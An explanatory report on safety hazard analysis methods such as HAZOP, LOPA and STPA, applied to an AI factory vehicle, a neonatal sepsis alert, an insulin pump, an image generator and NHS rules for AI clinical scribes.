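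*Identifying Ethical Hazards in Safety-Critical Systems* (Menon and Rainer, 2025) is about ethical hazards, such as loss of privacy, in robots that assist people at home. Its method looks for deviations from what the user expects instead of what the designer intended. For example, with the guide word "early", the analyst asks what would happen if the robot did something sooner than its user expected.

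*X-HAZOP* (Menon, Rainer and colleagues, 2025) describes two workshops, one with five university researchers and one with thirteen school pupils. The participants examined a robot that reminds people to take their medication, offers a video call when they seem lonely, and suggests exercises. They found three hazards not in the British standard on robot ethics. One was that a user might begin to doubt her own feelings because the robot keeps prompting her to socialise. Of the pupils who answered the question, 75% thought they would have missed at least one hazard without the guide words. But no group did the task without guide words, so we have only the pupils' impressions of whether they helped.

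Menon and colleagues caution that this approach would be harder to use with specialised factory robots, because people may know little about how they work. But workers still form expectations about a vehicle they see every day. Suppose it normally waits ten seconds after somebody loads it, and one day it leaves after two because the aisle is clear. A HAZOP based on the designer's intention might record no deviation, because the vehicle is working as designed, but a worker used to the ten-second wait may still be standing in front of it.

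Watson's *HCI HAZOP* adapts the method for research on how people interact with computers. It treats people as contributors to what happens rather than as sources of error, and considers harm from their point of view. Watson tried it in two online pilot studies and reports that it showed promise even when participants had no training in it. In the factory, workers might keep pressing the emergency stop when the vehicle approaches. A team looking for operator errors would probably call this misuse, but a team following Watson would ask the workers what worries them and might learn that the vehicle passes too close to a workbench.

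The studies by Chambers, Menon and Watson do not compare their guide words with another set on the same system, so the choice of guide words is still largely a matter of judgement. For a vehicle that works among people, the user's expectations seem at least as important as the model's internal workings.

### Failure modes and their risk numbers

In failure modes, effects and criticality analysis (FMECA), the team starts with a component and lists the ways it could fail. For each failure, the team records the causes, effects and current controls, and gives three scores, usually from 1 to 10. Severity measures how bad the effects are, occurrence measures how often the failure is likely to happen, and detection measures how hard it is to notice in time, so a high detection score is bad. The team multiplies the scores to get a risk priority number and usually deals with the highest numbers first.

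Chambers gives four examples:

| Failure | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Risk priority number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The vision system misreads its surroundings and may miss a person | 9 | 5 | 7 | 315 |
| Corrupted or biased data get into the training set | 8 | 3 | 9 | 216 |
| The path planner fails to decide what to do | 7 | 4 | 6 | 168 |
| An attacker feeds false signals to the sensors | 10 | 2 | 8 | 160 |

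The attack could make the vehicle miss a real obstacle, so it has the highest possible severity rating. It still ranks last, below a planning failure whose listed effects are poor routes, erratic movements and longer journeys. Erratic movements can also be dangerous, but Chambers rates the planning failure three points lower for severity.

This happens because a low occurrence score can offset a high severity score. The scores are only rankings, so multiplying them has no clear meaning. A death scored 10 is not 1.4 times as bad as a damaged machine scored 7. Small changes in the scores can also change the order. If the team gave the attack a 9 for detection instead of an 8, its number would rise to 180 and it would overtake the planning failure. If the team instead raised its occurrence score from 2 to 3, its number would rise to 240 and it would come second. The occurrence score is especially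 hard to judge here because an attack depends on somebody deciding to carry it out. A team can avoid the problem by reviewing every failure with a severity of 9 or 10 first and using the risk priority number only to order the rest.

A table arranged by component can also miss causes that come from people's habits. The controls Chambers lists against the attack are "basic cybersecurity protocols" and a filter on the sensor inputs. Thron, Ki-Aries and colleagues (2026), in *A Human Factors-Cyber-Safety Framework for Risk and Requirements in Critical Infrastructure*, argue that security assessments concentrate on technology and give too little weight to workarounds, gaps in training and procedures that do not fit the work. For example, a technician at the factory might leave a laptop connected to the vehicle overnight because logging in again takes ten minutes, and it is not obvious which component's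 row should include that.

### The fault tree

A fault tree starts with a loss and works back to its causes. Chambers puts a collision between the vehicle and a person or object at the top. Failures of control, path planning, obstacle detection and the data pipeline come below it, and the tree ends in eleven basic causes, including drift and gaps in the training data.

Fault trees use two main kinds of junction. Any one of the causes below an "or" junction is enough to produce the event above it, while the causes below an "and" junction must all occur together. If a team knows how likely the basic causes are, it can calculate the likelihood of the collision. Chambers does not give probabilities, so his tree shows only how the causes connect.

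One basic cause, insufficient or biased training data, appears in two places in the tree. Shared causes like this can make a system much less safe than it looks. Suppose a vehicle has two detectors, each of which misses a person once in 100 encounters. If they fail independently, both will miss the same person about once in 10,000 encounters. But if both miss people who are crouching, because both learned from pictures of people standing up, then when one fails the other almost always will too, and both will miss the same person about once in 100 encounters. The second detector would add almost no protection against this kind of failure, which is called a common-cause failure.

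In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) offer a way to obtain some of the missing numbers. They use HAZOP and fault trees to turn a safety target for a whole vehicle into a target for the probability that its model misclassifies a randomly chosen input. They then estimate this probability, accounting for how often each kind of input occurs in use. A detector that fails on shiny surfaces may be reliable in a factory with rough concrete floors but dangerous in one with polished floors. The estimate may therefore become too optimistic when the factory changes.

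### Multiplying the safeguards

A LOPA team first estimates how often an initiating event occurs. It then multiplies this frequency by the probability that each safeguard, or layer, fails when needed. The multiplication is valid only if the layers fail independently of one another and of the initiating event.

In the first of Chambers's two scenarios, drift causes a navigation error that could lead to a collision with an object. He assumes that this happens 0.1 times a year, or once in ten years. He lists four layers:

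- An anomaly detector inside the vehicle notices unusual behaviour and puts the vehicle into a safe state. It fails one time in ten.
- A human operator takes over by remote control. This also fails one time in ten.
- A second collision-avoidance system, which uses LiDAR, fails one time in a hundred.
- A hard-wired emergency stop button, which an operator has to press, fails one time in ten.

The expected frequency of a collision is therefore:

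0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.000001 a year

That is one collision in a million years. The target is one in 100,000 years, so the vehicle appears to be ten times safer than it needs to be.

Chambers gives every layer full credit in the calculation, even though he concludes from the study that teams cannot assume independence. His worksheet includes remarks on each layer's independence, where he notes that the anomaly detector may fail together with the main AI if both learned from similar data, and that a remote operator may be tired or slow to respond.

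The recalculation below does not come from Chambers. He treats the emergency stop as independent because its wiring does not rely on the AI software, but somebody still has to press the button. If that person is also the remote operator and is on the phone when the vehicle malfunctions, the emergency stop and the remote operator fail together as protection layers, so it is safer to count the operator only once. The anomaly detector should get no credit if it fails whenever the main AI does.

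| Layers counted | Calculation | Expected frequency | Compared with the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.1 | Once in 1,000,000 years | Ten times better |
| Operator counted once | 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 | Once in 100,000 years | Only just meets it |
| Operator counted once, no anomaly detector | 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 | Once in 10,000 years | Ten times worse |

The last row is pessimistic, because the detector would probably catch some errors that the main AI misses. But suppose the detector shares only half of the main AI's blind spots and still fails one time in ten on the rest. Its failure probability is then 0.55, and the expected frequency is about once in 18,000 years, which is still far from meeting the target.

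The operator may deserve more credit if different people are responsible for the override and the emergency stop. A worker beside the vehicle might press the stop button while the remote operator is on the phone. How likely this is depends on where the buttons are, how many people are nearby and whether they know they are allowed to stop production. However, one failure in ten may be too optimistic. It matches HSE's typical planning figure for an operator's action, but someone with three seconds to react could fail much more often.

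The calculation relies most on the second collision-avoidance system, which Chambers considers more independent because it uses a different type of sensor and a different algorithm. But the main AI uses LiDAR as well as cameras. Before accepting the figure of one failure in a hundred, a team should check whether the same surface or dust could confuse both systems.

A navigation error caused by drift may also recur every time the vehicle passes the same stack of plastic crates. Suppose drift sets in once in ten years and causes 100 errors before anyone notices. Even with all four layers at full credit, each error has a 1 in 100,000 chance of getting through, so the chance that at least one of the 100 does is about 1 in 1,000. The expected frequency is then once in 10,000 years, again ten times the target. Detecting drift quickly could therefore matter as much as adding another layer.

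In Chambers's second scenario, a person unexpectedly enters the vehicle's path. The target is stricter, at no more than one collision in a million years. The protection layers are the anomaly detector, laser scanners that force the vehicle to stop, the second LiDAR system, and fences. Chambers again starts from 0.1 events a year and gets one collision in ten million years. But the scanners and the LiDAR both rely on lasers, and if the same dust could disable both, the team should count only one. The estimate would then be one collision in 100,000 years, ten times the target rate.

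The estimate that someone steps in front of a vehicle once in ten years also seems very low for a busy shop floor. If it happened once a week, the original four layers would allow a collision about once in 20,000 years. The estimate may already account for the fences that keep people out, but then the calculation counts the fences twice.

The inputs are only examples, so the results don't show that the real vehicle would be unsafe. The calculations are useful mainly because they show which assumptions a company needs to check. In this case, the first two are who presses the emergency stop and what data the anomaly detector learned from.

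### The missing procedures

Operators appear throughout Chambers's worksheets as safeguards who monitor the vehicle, override it, intervene at certain points and press the emergency stop. But every node in the HAZOP is a part of the vehicle, such as its navigation or control system. No row examines the operators' instructions, their training, or how many vehicles one person has to watch.

Adelard recommends studying the whole system before the AI component. It also notes that operators may have to act as "intelligent supervisors" who can recognise when the AI is going wrong, which is harder than pressing a button when an alarm sounds. For example, an operator would need to know what the vehicle normally does around a reflective floor and which odd movements are harmless.

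Chambers's other work for HSE gives a further reason to study operators. For *Understanding How Industry Uses AI in HSE-Regulated Sectors*, Chambers, Anderson and colleagues (2025) collected 247 examples of AI use in 14 sectors from HSE staff and an anonymous online survey. The risks they identified include over-reliance on AI safety systems and loss of skills among workers. They recruited respondents mainly through LinkedIn, so the survey cannot measure how common these problems are. But if operators do lose skills, the one-in-ten failure probability will not stay constant, because someone who has not taken control of the vehicle for two years may respond more slowly than she did after her training.

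Chambers and colleagues define control measures as both technical and procedural, so a team could reasonably add procedures to the vehicle study. Suppose the factory had three written instructions:

1. Take remote control if the vehicle behaves abnormally.
2. After an emergency stop, check that the path is clear and restart the vehicle.
3. Tell the vehicle engineer before changing the layout of the floor.

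A procedural HAZOP might then produce the following rows, which are an illustration and not part of Chambers's study.

| Step | Guide word | Deviation | Flaw in the text | Departure by the operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Too late | The operator takes control after the vehicle has hit someone | The text does not explain what counts as abnormal | The operator is watching six vehicles and looking at another one |
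| 2 | Part of | The operator restarts the vehicle, but nobody investigates the stop | The text does not ask for a report | The text asks for a report, but the operator is behind schedule |
| 3 | Step omitted | The engineer does not know that the floor has changed | "Layout" does not cover a new floor coating or new packaging | A contractor who works at night has never seen the instruction |

The first row matters for the LOPA because the team cannot justify a failure probability for the remote override without knowing how many vehicles the operator watches. The factory might limit that number, or have the vehicle slow down whenever nobody is available to take over.

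The problem in the second row affects the performance monitoring that Chambers lists as a safeguard against drift. If operators restart the vehicle without reporting why it stopped, the engineer may not notice that stops near the plastic crates have doubled since March. If the vehicle automatically recorded the place and time of every stop, the engineer would have this information even on busy days.

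The third row concerns changes that can cause drift. Chambers recommends assessing the system throughout its life instead of only once, with certain events triggering a new assessment. He also warns that trigger-based reviews can miss risks that change over time. For example, the purchasing manager who orders clear plastic crates may not realise that this should trigger a review.

### HSE's position in 2026

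HSE has not adopted Chambers's method as policy, but it says the law requires a risk assessment for any use of AI that affects health and safety at work. Employers must also put controls in place to reduce the risk "so far as is reasonably practicable", and should address cybersecurity threats. These duties apply to AI because they come from general legislation, based on the Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974, that sets goals without prescribing how to achieve them.

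An employer could use HAZOP, LOPA or something simpler, but meeting a numerical target such as one collision in 100,000 years would not necessarily be enough. If the employer could reduce the risk further at little cost, for example by slowing the vehicle near workbenches, it would probably have to do so.

In the December 2025 version of its AI statement, HSE promised only to continue developing its approach, but its plans for 2026/27 include new, more specific guidance on how health and safety regulation applies to AI. HSE announced in June that it is also working with the trade body Automate UK and the Manufacturing Technology Centre on guidance for robots that work alongside people (*Britain's health and safety regulator to create its first ever joint industry*, 2026). It hopes to reassure companies that hold back because they fear breaking the law.

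HSE also plans to study how people in major hazard industries perform when they hand over some of their thinking to AI. The results could help a LOPA team decide how much credit to give an operator who is supposed to take control of a vehicle that almost never needs intervention.

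## A sepsis alert for newborns analysed with STPA

In Chambers's worksheets for the factory vehicle, operators appear only as safeguards. STPA puts them in the same diagram as the machines, because a person who gives commands can create a hazard just as software can. The method has four steps:

1. Decide which losses to prevent, which part of the system to study, and which hazards in that part could lead to the losses.
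2. Draw a control diagram, which shows who or what gives commands to whom and what information comes back.
3. Take each command in turn and work out when it would be unsafe.
4. Find out how each unsafe command could come about.

In *From Silos to Systems* (2024), Rismani, Dobbe and Moon applied these steps to three AI systems: an alert for sepsis in premature babies, an automatic insulin pump, and a program that generates images from text. They turned what they learned into a guideline called PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems) for people with no training in system safety.

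### The illness and the alert

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to an infection. Late-onset sepsis begins after a baby's first week and comes from bacteria in the baby's surroundings. According to figures that Rismani and colleagues cite, sepsis accounts for 13% of newborn deaths worldwide, and 39% of cases end in death or significant disability despite the treatments available in rich countries.

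Doctors can harm newborns by treating suspected sepsis too late or too soon. Its symptoms resemble those of other conditions. The standard laboratory test, a blood culture, checks whether bacteria grow from a blood sample, but it tends to reveal sepsis only when the illness is well advanced. Doctors therefore often prescribe antibiotics on suspicion, and these have side effects.

A hospital in the Netherlands is developing a model that estimates each baby's risk of sepsis and warns doctors before they suspect it. *Development and clinical impact assessment of a machine-learning model for early prediction* (2023) reports that the model uses routinely collected data. Its developers estimated the clinical benefit with a retrospective simulation, running the model on past patients' records. Such a simulation can show that an alert would have come before the diagnosis, but not what a doctor would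 have done about it.

When Rismani and colleagues studied the model, it was running in "shadow mode", meaning it calculated risks that doctors did not use. This is a good time for a hazard analysis, because many faults in clinical decision software reach patients before anyone finds them. *System Safety for Health Information Technology* (2025), which describes the use of STPA at the US Department of Veterans Affairs, warns that people discover most deficiencies in such software by chance. It gives figures of 83% for discovery in live care involving a patient and 31% for discovery in a routine test. These add up to more than 100%, so the categories must overlap.

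### How the researchers worked

The lead author carried out the analyses, and the co-authors reviewed them. The researchers also checked the results against published work and with subject-matter experts.

The amount of evidence differed a lot between cases. For the image generator, the lead author interviewed eight people and held a workshop with 15 participants, including artists and developers. For the insulin pump, she met regularly with two researchers who work on the type of algorithm it uses. For the sepsis alert, she relied mainly on the published paper and conversations with two people who helped build the model.

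The account of the ward therefore comes mostly from developers rather than from the doctors and nurses who would receive the alerts. A nurse might have mentioned, for example, that the ward's monitors already sound so often that staff silence them without looking.

Four graduate students tested an early draft of PHASE, and the researchers used their feedback to make the language clearer. The researchers don't report how many hazards the students found or missed, so the pilot doesn't show whether a beginner who follows the guideline will produce a good analysis. No one measured whether the analysis improved the alert or the babies' health.

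### Losses, boundaries and hazards

PHASE asks analysts to begin with the people who have a stake in the system and what they value. For the sepsis alert, these are the babies, their parents, doctors, nurses, hospital managers and the development team. The guideline then sorts losses into three kinds:

- Safety-critical losses are death, injury, and damage to property or the environment. Here the main one is harm to a baby.
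- Performance-related losses occur when the system does not do its job well enough. For the alert, they include wasted time and damage to a doctor's reputation.
- Sociotechnical losses are other harms to people and groups, such as the loss of a patient's privacy.

The supplement to the paper adds a loss of quality, both in the care and in the technology.

These losses can conflict. A missed infection may damage a doctor's reputation more than side effects from unnecessary antibiotics would, so a doctor who wants to protect herself might treat every baby who triggers an alert. PHASE recommends listing four to six losses and no more than ten, but leaves the people concerned to agree on which matter most.

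The analyst next decides where to draw the boundary, which should enclose something that the people or machines inside can control. Rismani and colleagues chose three boundaries for the sepsis alert and analysed each separately.

| Boundary | Main controllers | Examples of hazards |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing the data | The data team and the hospital's database manager | The training data have wrong labels, or there are too few of them |
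| Developing the model | The data scientist | The model is inaccurate, or nobody can interpret its output |
| Using the alert on the ward | The doctor and, in some hospitals, the alert system | The doctor diagnoses sepsis too late |

They list two more hazards on the ward. The doctor may wrongly diagnose sepsis and prescribe antibiotics, or may misunderstand the model's output.

The last of these, misunderstanding the output, harms a baby only if it leads to a late or wrong diagnosis, so it would fit better as a cause, and it reappears as one in step 4. The list also leaves out a baby who has an unnecessary blood test but no antibiotics. Very premature babies have little blood to spare, so a team could reasonably add "the baby undergoes a test it does not need". This affects the later steps because STPA requires analysts to link every unsafe command to a hazard.

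### The control diagram

In STPA, a controller can be a person, a piece of software or an organisation. It sends commands, called control actions, to a controlled process, and the information it gets back is called feedback.

Each controller also has a process model, which is its representation of the current situation, and a control algorithm, which it uses to choose what to do. If a doctor believes a baby has a mild cold, that belief is part of her process model. Her rule of waiting a few hours before testing a baby with a cold is part of her control algorithm. If the baby actually has sepsis, she may make a dangerous decision by following a sensible rule.

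Thomas (2024), in *STPA Introduction*, identifies the Mars Polar Lander's unsafe control action as shutting down the engines in the air, after misleading feedback from the legs had made the process model wrong.

The diagram puts the controllers with the most authority at the top. Downward arrows are commands, upward arrows are feedback, and sideways arrows are information passed between colleagues without limiting what either may do. The diagram for the ward has a doctor, a medical laboratory, a baby and the alert system. The doctor orders blood cultures from the laboratory, and diagnoses and treats the baby.

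Rismani and colleagues left nurses and parents out of the diagram to keep it simple, although they say that both would probably be involved. A team working from this diagram could miss an important safeguard and how it might fail. A nurse who feeds a baby every few hours may notice that it has become listless before the doctor or the model has any sign of trouble. If she stops mentioning such changes because the system has not raised an alert, the doctor loses a source of feedback.

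### How a test order can be unsafe

In PHASE, a complete description of an unsafe control action has five parts: the controller, the type (how the action is unsafe), the action, the context and the hazard. For example, a doctor (controller) does not give (type) an order for a blood culture (action) when a baby is developing sepsis (context), so the diagnosis comes too late (hazard). The context is essential because an order that is right for one baby can be wrong for another.

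Rismani and colleagues found twelve unsafe control actions on the ward. For the blood culture, they list failing to order it and ordering it unnecessarily, too late or too early. STPA also covers actions that last too long or end too soon, but only if the action has a duration, which a single blood culture does not. The last row of the table therefore uses a hypothetical order for repeated blood tests. The situations in the other rows are also illustrations, but the types of error come from the study.

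| How the order is unsafe | Example | How a hazard could follow |
|---|---|---|
| Absent | A baby is developing sepsis, but the doctor orders no test | The diagnosis comes too late |
| Unneeded | A healthy baby triggers an alert, and the doctor orders a culture | Bacteria from the skin get into the sample, and the doctor prescribes antibiotics |
| Late | The doctor waits for a second alert before she orders the culture | The diagnosis comes too late |
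| Too early | The doctor orders a culture before it can detect the infection | A negative result reassures her, and the diagnosis comes too late |
| Ended too soon (not in the study) | The doctor orders blood tests every 12 hours for two days, but cancels the rest after one normal result | Nobody notices when the baby gets worse |

The "too early" row shows how a hazard could arise even if the model is right, the doctor responds at once and the laboratory processes the sample correctly. The alert is meant to warn doctors before they suspect sepsis, but a blood culture is least informative at that stage. A negative result could lead the doctor to rule out sepsis, and the baby might then wait longer for treatment than it would have without the alert. This is an inference from what Rismani and colleagues say about blood cultures, but a doctor could quickly tell an analyst whether it is realistic.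 If it is, the hospital could tell staff not to rule out sepsis because of one early negative result.

Across their three cases, Rismani and colleagues sort unsafe control actions by what went wrong:

- Functional ones come from a controller that malfunctions, as when an insulin pump fails to release enough insulin or the alert system raises a false alarm.
- Others come from poor design decisions or misuse. For example, a data team might choose the wrong clinical variables for the model.
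- Communication and coordination problems include developers who receive the wrong safety requirements, or receive them too late to act on them.

The sorting helps a team decide who should fix a problem, but it can mislead. A false alarm is not necessarily a malfunction, because any model that predicts illness from imperfect signs will sometimes be wrong. A team that treats every false alarm as a fault to repair may fail to plan for the ones that remain.

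### Tracing a late order to its causes

Step 4 produces loss scenarios, which explain how an unsafe control action could happen. Analysts go through the diagram and ask whether each controller has a wrong picture of the situation or a poor way of deciding, and whether feedback is missing, late or incorrect. The unsafe control action in the "late" row can have causes in the model, the documentation and the doctor's understanding. The types of cause below come from the study, but the details are illustrative.

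**The model.** Rismani and colleagues list several hazards in data preparation, including training data that contain signs that a doctor already suspected sepsis. Suppose the old records show when a doctor ordered extra blood tests. Babies who had these tests were more likely to have sepsis, so the model learns to raise an alert when it finds such an order. It scores well on old records because doctors had already ordered the tests. On the ward, a doctor who relies on the model waits for an alert before ordering the tests, but the model doesn't raise one because she hasn't ordered them.

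The study does not report this flaw in the Dutch model, but the example shows why separate boundaries can be a problem. The cause lies in data preparation and the delay occurs on the ward, so a team that examined only the ward would notice the missing alert but not find its cause.

**The instructions and training.** Rismani and colleagues warn about alerts that give no guidance on what to do, and suggest better training. The hospital's instructions might read, "An alert means that a baby is at high risk of sepsis. Assess the baby promptly." One doctor may take "promptly" to mean within ten minutes, while another may finish her ward round first. The instructions also don't explain what the absence of an alert means. The model may have assessed the baby as low risk, or it may have received no new data since midnight.

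A doctor may assume that a baby without an alert is safe, or may have stopped taking alerts seriously. Rismani and colleagues describe alarm fatigue, in which frequent false alarms can lead staff to ignore or disable alerts.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how easily this can happen. Suppose a ward has 20 babies, the model assesses each one every hour, and it raises a false alarm in 1% of assessments. That makes 20 × 24 × 7 = 3,360 assessments and about 34 false alarms a week. If one baby a week develops sepsis and the model catches it, only about one alert in 35 is genuine.

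A doctor who assumes that the next alert is false will almost always be right. More training would not correct this assumption, because it is already accurate. The hospital would have to reduce the number of false alarms, for instance by raising the risk threshold for an alert. But with a higher threshold, some genuine alerts will come later or not at all, which can also cause late orders.

The PHASE guideline ends with the loss scenarios and does not cover writing safety requirements, which a team would normally do next. In this example, the data team could remove variables that reveal a doctor's suspicion. The hospital could add to its instructions that the absence of an alert does not rule out sepsis, and the software supplier could display the time of the model's last assessment. Rismani and colleagues see the ability to trace a harm to the people who can prevent it as a major advantage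 of STPA.

Knowing when the list of causes is complete is harder. PHASE tells analysts to brainstorm, and suggests that two to five scenarios for each unsafe action are usually easy to find. Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, proposes a more formal structure, partly because beginners can get stuck and partly so that reviewers can look for gaps. This would probably help the readers PHASE is meant for, because a beginner who stops after finding two plausible causes can't tell whether they have missed a more important one.

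Many of the causes may have little to do with the model. *A system safety approach to assessing risks in the sepsis treatment process* applied STPA to the treatment of children with sepsis and made 54 safety recommendations, most of them about organisational factors such as communication and workplace culture. The number of recommendations does not show which problems harm the most children, but it suggests that an accurate alert could still fail because a message did not reach the right person.

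### When an adviser becomes a controller

Rismani and colleagues drew two versions of the ward diagram because the hospital could make the alert system optional or compulsory for doctors. If it is optional, the doctor is at the top and alerts are feedback that she may take into account. If it is compulsory, the alert system is above the doctor and alerts are control actions. The software is the same in both diagrams, and a supplier could call it "decision support" in either case.

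A hospital policy can therefore change the control diagram. Consider two policies, both invented:

- "Doctors may consult the sepsis alert when they assess a baby."
- "Doctors must order a blood culture within one hour of a sepsis alert."

Under the first policy, a doctor can disregard a false alarm, but under the second she has to order a blood test or break the rule. With the invented numbers above, the ward would carry out about 34 unnecessary cultures a week under the second policy. Whoever sets the risk level that triggers an alert would also decide how many babies have blood taken, and that person may be a data scientist who has never worked on the ward.

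The change also affects which step of the analysis covers a problem. When alerts are optional, a false or missing alert is faulty feedback, which analysts examine in step 4 as a possible cause of a doctor's error. When doctors must act on alerts, a false or missing alert is an unsafe control action and belongs in step 3. Rismani and colleagues' list includes four such actions: the system gives no alert when the risk is high, gives a false alert, gives one too late, or gives too many.

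Their dividing line is whether doctors have to use the system. Requiring doctors to read an alert is much weaker than requiring them to follow it. A hospital that makes doctors open each alert takes some of their time but leaves the decision about testing to them. An analyst should find out exactly what the policy requires and draw the command accordingly.

The written policy may also differ from what happens on the ward. Suppose alerts are officially optional, but a doctor who disregards one has to explain her decision in writing, and managers criticised a colleague last year for missing a case. Most doctors would probably order the test. A diagram of actual practice would then place the alert system above the doctor, although one based on the policy would show her in charge. The reverse can happen when a compulsory alert goes off so often that staff find a way to silence it.

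Rismani and colleagues describe the Dutch project as having a "human in the loop" because a clinician always makes the final decision. This would still be formally true under the compulsory policy, but the doctor would be a much weaker safeguard against false alarms. A hospital that changes "may" to "must" in its policy should therefore put the change through a management-of-change review, even if the software stays the same.

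### Capabilities that outgrow their safeguards

A control diagram can also become outdated when the system learns to do something new. The PHASE guideline warns that some generative systems develop capabilities that amount to new control actions. The safeguards chosen for the earlier capabilities may then be too weak.

The sepsis model only calculates a risk, so it is unlikely to acquire new abilities by itself. But suppose the hospital adds a language model to summarise each baby's record beside the alert, and a later version also fills in the order for a blood culture, which the doctor confirms with one click. Previously, she had to open the record and write the order herself, and she sometimes noticed that the baby had already had a test that morning. The new function removes that check. The team's original table has no row for test orders prepared by the software, because the software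 could not prepare them when the team made the table.

Rismani and colleagues recommend updating the analysis when the control diagram changes, which works only if somebody notices the change. The team can partly address this by checking what the software has permission to do as well as what people use it for. If the software's account can write to the hospital's ordering system, the team can include that command in the diagram before anyone uses it.

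### An insulin pump and an image generator

No doctor checks each of the insulin pump's dosing decisions. A sensor measures the patient's glucose, an algorithm calculates how much insulin to give and when, and the pump delivers it. The algorithm uses reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error in which good results earn a higher score. It was still at the research stage when Rismani and colleagues analysed it.

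The hazards are that the patient receives more or less insulin than needed. Rismani and colleagues found 17 unsafe control actions for the device in operation, with causes including a faulty sensor, a damaged tube and a badly designed score. They also point out that the patient has no direct way to send feedback to the algorithm or the pump. For example, a patient who is about to go for a run may know that she will soon need less insulin, but the algorithm can respond only after her glucose falls. A wrong dose goes straight into the patient's body, whereas the doctor in the sepsis case can overrule a bad alert if the hospital's policy allows it.

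None of the 17 unsafe actions related directly to social or ethical risks, but the pump still has such risks. When Rismani and colleagues moved the boundary of the analysis to the design of the algorithm, they found that its training might leave out data from under-represented groups, and it would then give those patients unsuitable doses. This flaw would be hard to find by looking only at a sensor, a pump and one patient.

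Wrong outputs are much harder to identify with the image generator. In the analysis of its use, a hypothetical filmmaker generates pictures to plan a video for a client. The hazards are that she cannot make the video, that it does not meet the client's requirements, or that it spreads false and harmful information. A picture of an empty street might be right for one client and useless for another, so the context of an unsafe command includes what the client wants, which the client may not have explained.

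Rismani and colleagues found nine unsafe control actions in this use, including vague goals from the client and prompts that the program interprets badly. They found 22 in how developers prepare the training data and 16 in how developers combine the image model with filters. Many of these involve two teams that work to different deadlines. If the team responsible for ethical requirements is overloaded, for instance, the product team may go ahead with old filters that let harmful pictures through or block harmless ones. The totals depend partly on how finely an analyst divides the commands, so they don't show that preparing data is more dangerous than using the program.

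The idea of control also fits the image generator only loosely. The diagram treats the finished video as an automated controller that sends a message to its viewer. But a video cannot control whether viewers believe it, and two viewers may react in opposite ways. Rismani and colleagues acknowledge that describing every relationship as control and feedback makes it hard to represent shared decisions and social influence. On the ward, the same difficulty would arise when a doctor and a nurse discuss a baby they are worried about and decide together to order a test.

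## AI note-taking in clinics: a hazard log shared by maker and hospital

The hospital in the sepsis study was developing its own model, so one team could follow a problem from the training data to the ward. But hospitals often buy their software. An ambient scribe, for example, listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note. It usually comes from a company that doesn't know how a particular clinic works, and the clinic knows little about how the product works internally. England's National Health Service (NHS) therefore expects two hazard analyses, one from the maker and one from each organisation that uses the product.

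### Two standards

The maker follows the DCB0129 standard, and the hospital or GP practice follows DCB0160. Under both, a clinical safety officer, a clinician trained in digital safety, carries out the analysis. The officer records each hazard in a hazard log and rates its severity, usually from minor to catastrophic, and its likelihood, from very low to very high. A table combines the two into a risk rating, typically from 1 to 5. The officer then lists safeguards and rates the hazard again.

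A safety case report sets out the argument that a product is acceptably safe in its setting and summarises the evidence for it. *Assuring safe artificial intelligence in critical ambulance service response* contrasts this with treating a technology as safe once it has been shown to meet specific technical standards. A scribe could meet every encryption standard and still have a weak safety case if nobody has considered what happens when it records the wrong dose.

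A maker can reuse one safety case for all its customers. But Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues (2025) explain in *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards* that each organisation that deploys the product needs its own assessment, because DCB0160 covers the risks of that specific deployment.

The current versions of both standards date from 2018. According to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*, eleven focus groups met between January and July 2025. All wanted the standards to remain mandatory and found gaps in them, including in the governance of AI. A public consultation ran from 29 June to 11 September 2026, according to NHS England's *Review of digital clinical safety standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*. NHS England had not published a revised version of either standard by the time the consultation closed.

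Official pages differ on how binding the standards are. NHS England's *Clinical risk management standards* calls compliance mandatory, but the review explains that health bodies must "have regard to" the 2018 versions, which is a weaker duty. Parliament has since strengthened the law. Since July 2025 the law has allowed standards that health bodies "must comply" with, and since February 2026 the duty can extend to IT suppliers. NHS England expects future revisions to be made under these powers.

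### What NHS England expects of makers and hospitals

NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* requires makers to complete the DCB0129 documents, add safeguards against misuse, and provide evidence of real-world benefit in the type of NHS setting where they propose to sell the product. They must also register with the medicines and devices regulator, at least in Class 1, the lowest class of medical device. A product that only transcribes speech is probably not a medical device, but one that uses generative AI to summarise it probably is.

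Hospitals must appoint a clinical safety officer, complete the DCB0160 documents and a data protection assessment, connect the scribe to their patient records, and train staff. They must also make sure users review and approve each output before anyone acts on it. Once the scribe is in use, they should audit notes and analyse the results independently of the maker. A hospital can run a pilot for up to four months, but the supplier must still meet all the requirements.

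The guidance also warns that users can change what the product does. Many scribes accept typed instructions about style or content. If a doctor adds "list anything I forgot to ask", the product is now used to advise on the consultation as well as record it, and the maker's hazard log may not cover that use.

NHS England keeps a registry of suppliers, but the suppliers certify themselves. NHS England's *Adopting ambient scribing products in health and care settings* says that officials make only preliminary checks that the evidence is complete, and do not endorse any supplier. As of May 2026, the same page says that NHS organisations have instructions to deploy the technology "at pace", while example hazard logs are still to come. A small GP practice may therefore have to write its first hazard log for a scribe without an official example.

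### A dropped "not"

Suppose a patient stopped taking warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, before an operation. At the follow-up visit the surgeon says, "We're not going to restart the warfarin until I've seen the scan." The AI scribe drafts "Restart warfarin." The surgeon signs the note, a copy goes to the patient's GP, and the GP prescribes the drug. The loss is a serious bleed, and the hazard is a signed note that reverses the surgeon's instruction.

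The case is invented, but real products make similar errors. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested three commercial scribes on recorded and scripted consultations. In one consultation, a doctor offered a choice between two antibiotics and the note listed both as prescribed. In another, the note recorded half the paracetamol dose the doctor had specified.

The dropped "not" has at least two possible causes in the software. The speech recogniser may have missed a quiet word, or the language model that writes the summary may have shortened a conditional plan into a definite one. A better microphone would help only with the first cause. For the second, the maker could have the software copy instructions about medicines word for word.

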